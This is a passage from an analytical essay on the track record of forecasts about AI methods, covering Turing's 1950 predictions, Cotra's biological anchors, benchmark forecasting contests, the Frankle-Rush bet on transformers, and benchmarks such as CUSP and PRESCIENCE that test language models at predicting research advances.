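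In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most computation would go to "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms". This forecast now looks impressive, and many researchers would have laughed at the part about neural networks. But genetic algorithms never became a major use of computers. Kurzweil also expected an evolutionary procedure to wire the networks, but developers use gradient descent, and he expected circuits made of carbon nanotubes, but the industry still uses silicon. He gave no separate probability for neural networks, so nobody can tell how much he preferred them to genetic algorithms.

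### Turing's forecasts of 1950

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) contains a quantity, a date and a method, so the three can be compared within one person's work. Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

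A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the main memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000. Turing was right that such machines would exist, but he probably greatly underestimated how much memory the game requires. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 binary digits each, take up about 2.8 trillion digits, or 2,800 times his figure, although a smaller program might also manage the game. He was further off about speed. He thought computers probably didn't need to become any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Moravec later took almost the opposite view, and the history of neural networks supports Moravec.

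Whether Turing got the date right depends on which program the grader accepts as meeting his standard. No program met it by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. This just met the standard, but critics said that the persona excused its strange answers. In 2024 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations, although each person talked to only one partner. The rule that Fye and colleagues used allows Turing an error of 15 years, so his forecast succeeds only if the grader accepts Eugene Goostman.

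Turing did better on the method. He estimated that he could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, so about sixty people would need fifty years to write a billion digits, provided they discarded nothing. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed building a fairly simple program that resembled a child's mind, then educating it. He was forecasting, at the broadest level of specificity, that machines would learn instead of following complete instructions, and he did so before AI was an organised field. The forecast was also uncertain, because for much of the next forty years many leading researchers wrote knowledge into their programs by hand.

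Turing was much less definite about how the machine would learn. He suggested rewards and punishments, random changes that an experimenter would keep or discard, and possibly a built-in system of logic. Developers use rewards to train language models, but the models learn most of what they know by predicting text, which he did not mention. He did not know whether to begin with chess or with teaching the machine English, and recommended trying both.

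Turing's record therefore goes against the expectation that methods are harder to foresee than quantities, at least at this broad level. He did prefer learning because of a quantity, but it was the cost of a programmer's time, not the price of compute. This is weak evidence because it is a single famous case, and people still read Turing's paper partly for what it got right.

### Mistaking the current method for the future

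Turing imagined a method that hardly existed. Forecasters more often make the mistake of assuming that future AI will be a better version of the present kind. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an Epoch AI essay, describes several generations of this mistake.

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Networks that learned their own rules were already winning image recognition contests. Erdil quotes Frey and Osborne's claim a little unfairly, because they also argued that machine learning was extending automation to less routine work. A few years later, most successful AI systems learned from examples that people had labelled, and economists began to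 describe AI as a technology for making predictions cheaper. Systems that write text and create pictures then made that description look narrow. Erdil thinks people who now speak of "generative AI" are repeating the mistake.

His best illustration is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could do. It contains none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics. Ng was describing the present, but anyone who had used the table as a forecast would have gone badly wrong, even though the family of methods stayed the same. Christiano made his argument for planning around known methods in the same year. He was right to take seriously the possibility that neural networks would continue to lead, but that was not enough to predict what they would be able to do.

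Even a calculation that looks careful can contain the same error. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automating them would be worth the cost in 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. A 15% cost saving on those tasks raises their productivity by 17.6%, and 4.6% × 17.6% is about 0.8%. The 20% figure describes the language models of 2023. If new methods doubled the share of tasks that AI could affect, the estimate would double too. The ten years run until 2034, so nobody can grade the forecast yet.

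Erdil accepts that extending a trend is often the better way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do a little. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to start from what the human brain needs. He estimates that 10¹⁵ operations a second and 10²⁴ operations of training should be enough, together with a learning algorithm that takes up much less than 100 megabytes, since the human genome is no larger. AI developers already have the compute but not the algorithm. He assumes that finding it will take more total computation than has been spent so far (at most about 10³⁰ operations) but no more than 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for what evolution could have used. If each factor of ten in that range is equally likely, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model. The calculation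 avoids the mistake of assuming that the current method will continue, but it doesn't predict what the new method will be.

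## Dated forecasts about AI methods since 2020

Erdil's calculation resembles an earlier one that is now old enough to check. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a report on what she called *biological anchors*. She made several guesses at how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI. One started from the computing power of the brain, and another from all the computation that animal brains did during evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute, with a forecast centred on the 2050s.

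### Spending, chips and algorithms

Cotra's forecast depended on how fast three quantities would grow: the money companies spend on training, the number of operations a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use each operation. Their product is *effective compute*. Scott Alexander's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares her assumptions with later measurements by Epoch AI. John Crox had collected those measurements to check Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model.

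Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of compute, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and measured efficiency tripled each year. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold, which over five years is the difference between a 600-fold and a 140,000-fold increase. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from underestimating the growth of physical compute, which was faster partly because companies trained their models for longer, something neither forecaster had allowed for.

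Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's measurement of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She then assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad task that nobody could yet measure. Even without this adjustment, her estimate would have been far too low.

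According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while the leading language models were being applied to tasks no earlier system could do. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, since a measurement on small networks would miss most of that advantage.

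Algorithmic efficiency is the only one of the three quantities that includes methods nobody has invented yet, so the error could mean that new methods are unpredictable. It could also be because Cotra gave that quantity the least attention, and nobody can tell how much better she would have done with more. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values where it should have used ranges. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data. A forecaster can predict the rate of improvement more accurately without knowing which inventions will cause it.

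Cotra's report also assumed that large neural networks, trained in roughly the existing way, would be enough. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method too large to describe as a gain in efficiency. Alexander finds no such change by 2026 and treats reasoning models as a bend in one trend, which Cotra had not measured. Her assumption about the method family has therefore held up better than her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her date is harder to judge because the arguments against it are also forecasts. Alexander calls the 2050s no longer plausible, and Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters the measured rates.

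### A contest on mathematics problems

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best model had solved about 7% of them when the benchmark appeared in January 2021. The superforecasters predicted about 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they predicted a rise from 44% to 57%, and the actual score was 68%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, Steinhardt himself had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did.

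"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. It forecast that, if this continued, substantial progress would require "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale".

The winning model, Google's Minerva, allows a rough test of that statement. Its developers started from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that solved 8.8% of the problems. They trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and it solved 33.6%. Then they generated many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. The model wrote out its working each time, a technique called *chain of thought* that other Google researchers had described in January 2022.

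DeepMind's Gopher, a very large model built on the older advice about model size, scored 60% on MMLU. Chinchilla, a smaller model that DeepMind trained on more text with about the same compute, scored nearly 68%.

In both cases the superforecasters came close to the score of a large model without the newest improvements. They forecast 13% on MATH, where such a model scored 8.8%, and 57% on the other benchmark, where one scored 60%. Better data and new techniques accounted for most of their error. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters presumably meant to allow for some such improvements. They were also unlucky with the deadline. Google published Minerva at the very end of June 2022, and the best published MATH score before it was 6.9%. If the contest had closed a week earlier, their MATH forecast would have been too optimistic.

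Steinhardt did much better the next year, when he forecast scores for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. He may have learned to allow for improvements he couldn't name.

Forecasters can also badly underestimate quantities. In a tournament in late 2022, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. A few months later, Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

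### Forecasts that named a method

Benchmark contests test foresight about methods only indirectly. Four well-known documents since 2021 named methods in advance:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. It tells the story of AI year by year.
- Gwern wrote down expectations for the next two years in 2022, and later added comments on how they had turned out.
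- Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just left OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024.
- "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others, appeared in April 2025.

None of them gives a probability for each method, so the table can only say whether a forecast came true.

| Forecast | Made | Level of specificity | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: huge transformers trained on text and images, adapted into chatbots by 2022 | 2021 | Type of architecture, already leading | Right about chatbots, about a year early on images |
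| Kokotajlo: running models for longer before they answer replaces making them bigger | 2021 | Way of using a trained model | Right about running longer |
| Gwern: PaLM will remain the largest dense transformer | 2022 | Size of a known architecture | Right for leading models of published size |
| Gwern: more gains from inner monologue | 2022 | Way of using a trained model | Right |
| Gwern: diffusion takes over video | 2022 | Type of procedure | Right |
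| Gwern: mixtures of experts may become useful, perhaps not with the existing routers | 2022 | Type of architecture | Right about usefulness, doubtful about routers |
| Gwern: networks without attention may catch up | 2022 | Type of architecture | Not so far |
| Gwern: continual learning appears by itself in models that keep training | 2022 | Training procedure | Not in practical use by Gwern's 2025 update |
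| Aschenbrenner: large gains from much longer reasoning | 2024 | Way of using a trained model | Right within three months |
| AI 2027: models stop reasoning only in text by March 2027 | 2025 | Type of architecture | Not yet due |
| AI 2027: a leading model that never stops training, by January 2027 | 2025 | Training procedure | Not yet due |

Most of the correct forecasts were about methods that had already been published, and in several the forecaster predicted only that people would use a known method more. Picking which published methods will succeed still takes judgement, because most are never widely used. But it is easier than describing a method that nobody has published.

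The forecast about PaLM was the most precise. In a *dense* network, every weight takes part in processing every word. Gwern based the forecast on the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues had just published, which implied that PaLM was too large for the amount of text it had read. Their result is often simplified to a rule of 20 pieces of text for each weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per piece of text, so the best size *N* for a compute budget *C* follows from

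*C* = 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*².

PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which gives an *N* of about 145 billion, roughly a quarter of its actual size.

Under the same formula, a dense network of 540 billion weights becomes the right size once builders have 14 times as much compute, which would have taken about two years at the growth rates of the time. The forecast held for longer than the formula implied, because developers came to prefer smaller networks that were cheaper to run, and used mixtures of experts when they wanted more weights. The one exception to the forecast as worded is Tele-FLM-1T, a dense model with a trillion weights that a Chinese group published in July 2024, but it was never among the leading systems. The largest commercial developers no longer publish the sizes of their models.

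In a mixture of experts, a small part of the network called a *router* selects which of many sub-networks, or experts, process each piece of text. Gwern wrote that these designs "may finally start to be genuinely useful", but doubted that routers of the current kind were the right approach. Mixtures of experts did become standard. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them at a time. Gwern later commented that the doubt about routers was justified too, because the new designs combine many small experts with a part that is always active. That assessment is generous, since most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 small experts and a router still selects eight of them for each piece of text. The original sentence also said only that the designs "may" become useful, so no outcome could have proved it wrong.

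Gwern also expected at least one surprise as large as the rise of diffusion models. The later comment identifies it as the launch of ChatGPT, a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient interface. ChatGPT owed little to a new method, but its popularity surprised people. Gwern says the most important wrong prediction on the list, which was also about people, was that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

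### Longer reasoning, forecast three times

Reasoning models are the clearest example of a new method since 2020, and three of the documents anticipated them in some form. The earliest was by Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2021 that making models bigger would go out of fashion during the 2020s, and that developers would make models run for longer before answering. He expected developers to do this with "bureaucracies", in which many calls to a model, each with its own instructions, pass work to one another like departments in an office. Some GPT-3 users had already noticed that it did better at arithmetic when it wrote out its working, but few people then thought of this as the main route to progress.

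The reasoning models that appeared in 2024 were simpler than the bureaucracies Kokotajlo predicted. Each was a single model trained to write a long chain of thought and make good use of its length. Systems of many cooperating agents came later and look more like his bureaucracies. He was right that models would use more compute per answer, but only partly right about how they would use it.

His story also got both the date and the method wrong for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He expected AI to match expert players in 2025, by training a giant transformer inside such a bureaucracy. Meta's Cicero reached the level of strong human players in 2022, by combining a language model of only 2.7 billion weights with a separate planning program.

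Gwern forecast in 2022 that gains from inner monologue, another name for chain of thought, would continue. The technique was already in print by then, and the gains were large. Gwern also suggested that a model could invent hard questions, answer each one many times, and train on the answers that most of its attempts agreed on. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose makers published their procedure in January 2025, learned mainly from problems with answers that a program could check. A laboratory that followed Gwern's suggestion would have been working in the right area, but agreement among attempts is a weaker training signal than checked answers.

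Aschenbrenner gave the most detailed argument. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (pieces of words) a minute. By that measure, a model that could use only a few hundred tokens coherently could do a few minutes of work on each problem, and one that could use a few million could do months of work. He thought a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, check themselves and correct mistakes over such lengths. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

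Aschenbrenner correctly forecast a method and gave a reason, but the base rate was high. He had worked at OpenAI until that spring, and the press had been reporting on a secret reasoning project there since November 2023. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a well-informed observer in June 2024 gave the idea a 50% chance of producing the next big advance, and Aschenbrenner gave it 90%. He would gain log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. If an equally informed observer in August 2021 had given it 10% and Kokotajlo 30%, Kokotajlo would gain 1.58 bits. An early forecast can therefore earn more credit than a later one made with more confidence.

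### Reasoning without words

Of the method forecasts that are still unresolved, AI 2027 makes the boldest. It predicts a breakthrough in March 2027 in *neuralese*, a design that feeds a model's internal numbers back into it and could carry more information than text. When a reasoning model works through a problem in text, it passes information forward one token at a time. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from, each carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. Inside the network, the same position might hold 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits. Researchers at Meta tried a version of the idea on a small scale in 2024.

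In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt made the opposite forecast in 2025, that language models will still reason in text at the end of 2027. Lunt agrees that the lack of such feedback is a weakness. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can do at most 96 sequential steps before it must produce a token. A transformer keeps stored results from every layer, and later tokens can use them, so Lunt goes too far in claiming that everything except the written words disappears between tokens. But results from the upper layers can't return to the lower ones unless the model writes them down.

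Lunt disputes the date, arguing that networks with feedback are difficult to train and expensive to run, for the same hardware reason that favoured the transformer over recurrent networks. That reason is about as strong an argument against neuralese in 2027 as the information argument is for it. Both forecasts could be wrong, if a developer adopts neuralese between April and December 2027.

In early 2026 the forecasters graded their own scenario's forecasts for 2025. They estimated that the measured quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. This grading doesn't cover the methods in the table, because the scenario places them in 2027.

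### The wager on attention

In 2022, the machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet against it. Manifold, a website where people trade on such questions with play money, gives the terms in *Is attention all you need?*

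Rush explained his side in an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. He had been preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and had concluded that nothing important had. Code from 2017 still looked much like current code. He wondered whether the next five years would be the same, and he was interested in a rival called S4, a *state-space model*. In its simplest form, it keeps a running summary *h* of fixed size and updates it for each new item *x*:

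*h*ₜ = *A* × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* × *x*ₜ.

This resembles the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced, but the update uses only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, so a chip can compute all the steps in parallel during training. The summary also stays the same size however long the text gets, whereas a transformer stores data for every earlier word.

Even so, Rush told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Training a very large model takes years of planning, so companies avoid big design changes. Chip makers then build hardware for the transformer, which continues Hooker's lottery. Rush said he had bet as an optimist about science who wanted to believe that a lab with a small budget could still find something radically new. MLSys' *Do we need Attention?*, the abstract of a later talk by Rush, still treated the matter as an open question. Frankle did not change his mind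 either, judging by the title of a November 2024 interview, Effron (2024), *Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely*.

### Whether a hybrid is a transformer

Since then, developers have mixed the two designs. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* describes Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The version with 397 billion weights has 60 layers. In each group of four, three layers use a mechanism that has a fixed-size memory and needs less computation, and one uses full attention. Only 15 layers therefore compare every token with every other. For a passage of 100,000 tokens, this cuts the number of comparisons from about 600 billion to 150 billion. The number still quadruples when the passage doubles in length. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* makes the same point about a similar model, Kimi Linear.

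Hybrid models combine linear-attention layers, which need less compute, with a few layers of full attention. The linear layers keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text, which must eventually lose details that the full-attention layers can recover. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, 2025) recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer to match a transformer's recall of earlier text.

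Specialists disagree about what to call these designs. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, regards Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state-space parts, but some other hybrids, such as IBM's Granite 4.0, as state-space models with transformer parts. Raschka allows that they could all reasonably go in one category. Another Manifold question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts a model as a transformer if attention does most of the mixing between words, and it includes "linear" attention, the family to which Qwen's lower-compute layers belong. Qwen3.5 is a transformer by that rule, though a stricter judge could point out that three quarters of its layers don't use the 2017 kind of attention.

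Rush had anticipated such a problem. When Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count as a rival, Rush answered that it might not if it was built mostly of attention layers, and that he would have to discuss it with Frankle. A Manifold trader later reported Rush's ruling that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if its experts are transformers. The term "transformer-like" is broad enough that most hybrids would count in Frankle's favour.

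With less than three months left in the bet, Frankle is well ahead. *Transformers or Not?*, a June 2026 newsletter from TheSequence, calls the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI because it improves so reliably with scale. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* says its author knows of no leading language model that uses Mamba or RWKV, two of the best-known alternatives, except in combination with attention. They perform about as well as attention in small and medium-sized models, but seem to fall behind in the largest. According to Latent Space, Microsoft had put a version of RWKV on 1.5 billion Windows machines by the end of 2024, but that doesn't help Rush because the bet is about the best scores, not wide use.

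Forecasters on different websites give Frankle very different odds. Manifold's traders put his chance at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) is almost the same question, and forecasts there rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025. Scored against even odds, a forecast of 98% gains 0.97 bits if Frankle wins and loses 4.6 if he doesn't, while a forecast of 64% gains 0.36 or loses 0.47. Manifold's traders may be allowing for an unexpected ruling on hybrids, or they may have little reason to correct the price because they trade with play money.

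### How few questions ask about methods

The Metaculus question had 19 forecasters in November 2025. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the site's two most popular questions about when general AI will arrive had thousands of forecasts. Grace's large surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 were also about abilities, with questions about when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. One milestone limits how many games of Go a program may train on, but none names a technique.

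Most of the other questions about methods drew few participants. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 16%, with five traders. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, on whether that model will be transformer-like, stood at 63%, with ten traders. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) was posted in July 2020 and concerned language models in December 2025. Its 66 forecasters came to put the chance at 94%, and the leading models that month were descendants of the transformer.

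Dated forecasts about methods are scarce partly because methods are hard to define. On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, traders asked whether Mamba, Monarch Mixer and a kind of diffusion model counted as transformers. A question about a method needs an agreed classification of designs, including ones that engineers will put together after the question opens, whereas hundreds of benchmarks already exist for questions about abilities.

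Another limitation of these questions is that they ask only whether the leading method will keep its place, so a forecaster can do well on all of them by predicting no change. That prediction was correct for Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, which resolved to "no" at the end of 2024. People who predicted in 2020 that transformers would last five years deserve some credit, because the architecture was then only three years old. But these questions don't test whether anyone knows what would replace the transformer. Testing that would require forecasters to divide their probability among named alternatives, with a share for designs that nobody has proposed.

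Expert opinion is hardly more specific. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The question had no deadline and didn't define how much a system could change and still count as a "current approach". A reasoning model might count as a scaled-up language model or as something new, so both sides could later claim to have been right.

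## Tests in which the forecaster sees only earlier research

A forecast that assigns probabilities to possible successors to the transformer could take years to check. Researchers can get results sooner by choosing a past date, hiding everything published after it from the forecaster, asking what will come next, and comparing the answer with what happened. Most of these tests use language models, because a model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends, while people can't forget the later research they have read.

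The difficulty of such a test depends on how much the question reveals about the answer. Someone testing a model on the research of 2016 could ask it to describe the next leading translation system, show it four designs and ask which would win, or give it the papers that the transformer's inventors drew on and ask what would follow from them. Showing the designs or the papers makes the task much easier, because someone who knows the answer has already done part of the forecaster's work by choosing them. Most tests so far have included hints of this kind.

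### Choosing an approach and proposing one

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The 1,141 advances in AI come from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards, and most of the others come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the summary of each advance into questions of up to four types, and a model from another company removed faulty questions.

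The table shows GPT-5.4's results on advances that appeared after its August 2025 cutoff. GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the six models at choosing and proposing approaches.

| What the model has to do | Questions in the full set | Simple comparison | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an advance will happen by a given month | 6,411 | 50% by guessing | 49.1% |
| Choose the successful approach from four options | 4,128 | 25% by guessing | 79.2% |
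| Propose an approach | 4,135 | None | 5.04 out of 10 |
| Name the month of the advance | 2,755 | 0.857 out of 1 by always naming the average date | 0.270 out of 1 |

The score for proposals averages four marks, and only one of them measures whether the proposal matched the approach that succeeded. GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 out of 10 on that mark, and the other five models scored between 2.1 and 2.3. Under the grading instructions, a 3 or 4 means that the proposal is in roughly the right area but lacks the key specifics of the method. GPT-5.4's proposals were much more detailed than GPT-4o's (6.2 versus 2.9 for technical detail) but only slightly closer to what researchers went on to do (3.3 versus 2.2 for matching).

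Under the scoring formula, a model that gives its choice a probability of 0.79, divides the rest equally among the other three options and is right 79% of the time gains about 0.93 bits per question over guessing. That gain is large relative to a base rate of one in four, but the four options help the model, since a real forecaster would first have to produce a list that contained the right answer.

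GPT-5.4's proposals did sometimes come close. One question asked how a system could write a complete software project from scratch by September 2025. GPT-5.4 proposed keeping a graph of the project's requirements, files and dependencies, writing each file to fit the graph, and using tests to correct both. A paper published that month used a similar graph, and the proposal scored 8 out of 10 for matching it. GPT-5.4 had nearly predicted a specific published design, but the paper appeared only a month after the model's cutoff, so related ideas may already have been circulating.

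Another of the showcased successes is less impressive. DeepSeek R1, with a cutoff of July 2024, chose the right option for GLM-4.5, a Chinese language model from August 2025. That option was a mixture of experts, which developers were already using by R1's cutoff, so R1 predicted only that a known method would remain useful. Its predicted date for the advance, July 2026, was also eleven months late.

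A language model graded all the proposals, and its scores on 60 examples correlated at only 0.34 with those of human graders. The difference between 3.3 and 2.3 is therefore uncertain, though only a very large error could turn 3.3 into a good match.

### What the high and low scores measure

GPT-5.4 chose the right approach for 83.0% of advances from before its training cutoff and 79.2% of those from after it, and its average score for proposals was the same for both. If models had memorized the papers in their training text, they should do much better on the earlier advances. Wu and colleagues conclude that access to knowledge is not enough to explain how well the models forecast. The questions may also contain clues that work equally well on both sides of the cutoff.

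The four options probably contain clues to the answer. GPT-4o took the correct option from the paper's summary and invented the other three. It was instructed to make them equally long and convincing, but a method that somebody got to work may still read differently from three that a language model made up. A test for this could show a model the options without the question and measure how often it picked the right one. Human reviewers also disagreed with about one in seven of the multiple-choice questions that the automatic check had kept.

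A worse problem with the yes-or-no questions is that some of the "no" answers may be wrong. GPT-4o wrote the "no" versions by altering a real result, for example by raising a score or adding a condition. One paper reported that interactions between metal atoms dominate in certain catalysts. GPT-4o added the condition that the particles be smaller than 2 nanometres. The official answer became "no" because the paper's summary did not mention that size, but the altered claim may still be true. In a trial on 500 advances, GPT-5.4 scored only 60% on these questions even when it could search the whole web, including the papers themselves. A score near 50% is therefore poor evidence that models can't tell which advances will happen.

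The choice of events also distorts the results on timing. All six models tended to predict advances later than they occurred, GPT-5.4 by a median of six and a half months. But the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 correctly gives each of 100 possible advances an even chance of arriving by March 2026, and so predicts that month for each. About 50 arrive by then and enter the test, and her date is too late for nearly all of them. The test leaves out the 50 or so that arrive later, for which her date was too early. The models may be too cautious, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also look too cautious on this test.

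The same trial also measured how much the earlier literature helps. On the 123 advances after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 82% of the time without a search, 77% with a search limited to earlier material, and 92% with an unlimited search. The fall from 82% to 77% could easily be due to chance. Reading more of the earlier research slightly raised the score of its written proposals, from 5.06 to 5.29.

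### AI papers and human forecasters

On the AI questions alone, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 81.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 76.5% of the time, but the six models averaged only 54.3%. GPT-5.4's proposals in AI scored 5.06, almost the same as its overall average. These figures appear to combine advances from before and after each model's cutoff, so they aren't pure forecasts. Neural network architectures are the subfield closest to the question of methods, and the models' predicted dates were less accurate there than in any other AI subfield that Wu and colleagues list. But that subfield had only about ten test papers, far too few to show that architectures are unusually hard to predict.

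They also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI advances, giving both the same earlier evidence.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the advance would happen | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which of four approaches would produce it | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| When it would appear, out of 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The gap in choosing approaches is too large to be chance, but people had an advantage over the model because they took part after many of the advances had already happened. They were supposed to skip any papers they recognised, but a person can fail to recognise a paper and still know where the field went. Somebody who has spent a year using reasoning models will find reinforcement learning a natural answer to a question about early 2024. GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, had no such knowledge. The experiment is therefore open to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff found in his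 students, who could not set aside a known outcome even when they tried.

GPT-4o was also far behind the best model. GPT-5.4 scored 81.7% on AI questions, higher than the 67% that people scored, but the two scores come from different sets of questions, and GPT-5.4 may have been trained on some of the papers.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of real ideas for the same research goal and asked which had performed better on benchmarks. Language models without special training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs. On questions about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%.

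This suggests that past results contain usable information about which methods will work, and that most experts don't use it well. But the team's model was right only 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, a gain of only about 0.05 bits per pair over guessing. Choosing between two finished ideas is also much easier than predicting which of all the ideas people might try will become the leading method.

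### Starting from the right papers

In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the summary of a real future paper. The dataset contains about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, and the test uses those from the last twelve months of that period. The model receives the titles and summaries of the earlier works that most influenced each paper, about three on average. Another model scores each generated summary from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one, and its rankings agree with those of experts nearly as well as the experts agree with one another.

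GPT-5, whose training text ended just before the test period, scored 5.64, or 5.86 when it could also search the whole earlier literature. A random paper from the same broad field scored 1.27. One of the influential works, picked at random and submitted as the answer, scored 4.31, so the hint alone accounts for more than two thirds of the gap between a random paper and GPT-5 without search.

In one example, the hint included papers on questions that a language model can't answer from the text it has been given, and a paper showing that a model's internal numbers can separate true statements from false ones along a single direction. GPT-5 proposed finding a similar direction for unanswerable questions and using it to make the model decline to answer them. The real paper had done almost exactly this, and the proposal scored 9. The new method was a fairly short step from those papers, but someone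 still had to know which papers to combine.

Another task in the same set gave programs the names of a future paper's authors and had them rank earlier works by how likely they were to influence it. If three earlier works had influenced the paper, for example, the task counted how many of them were among the program's first three guesses. The best programs were right about 6 or 7% of the time, which shows how hard it is to find the right papers. To use the earlier example of combining known components, models are fairly good at describing a combination once they have the parts, but poor at choosing the parts.

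Ajith and colleagues also had models produce a year of imaginary research, adding each new paper to the record that later ones could use. The imaginary papers were less varied than that year's real papers, and over the months they became more like the earlier imaginary ones. Forecasts made this way would probably give too little weight to neglected approaches, such as the one that led to diffusion models.

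### Warning signs in the number of papers

A forecaster could also ignore the content of papers and treat the number on each topic as a general trend. This works badly over one year. Ajith and colleagues sorted the AI papers into 202 topics and tried to predict how each topic's share would change. Extending a straight line accounted for 15% of the variation between topics. The best method, which used the past influence of the researchers working on each topic, accounted for 17%. These methods were simple and better ones may exist, but the trends are clearly much less regular than those in compute.

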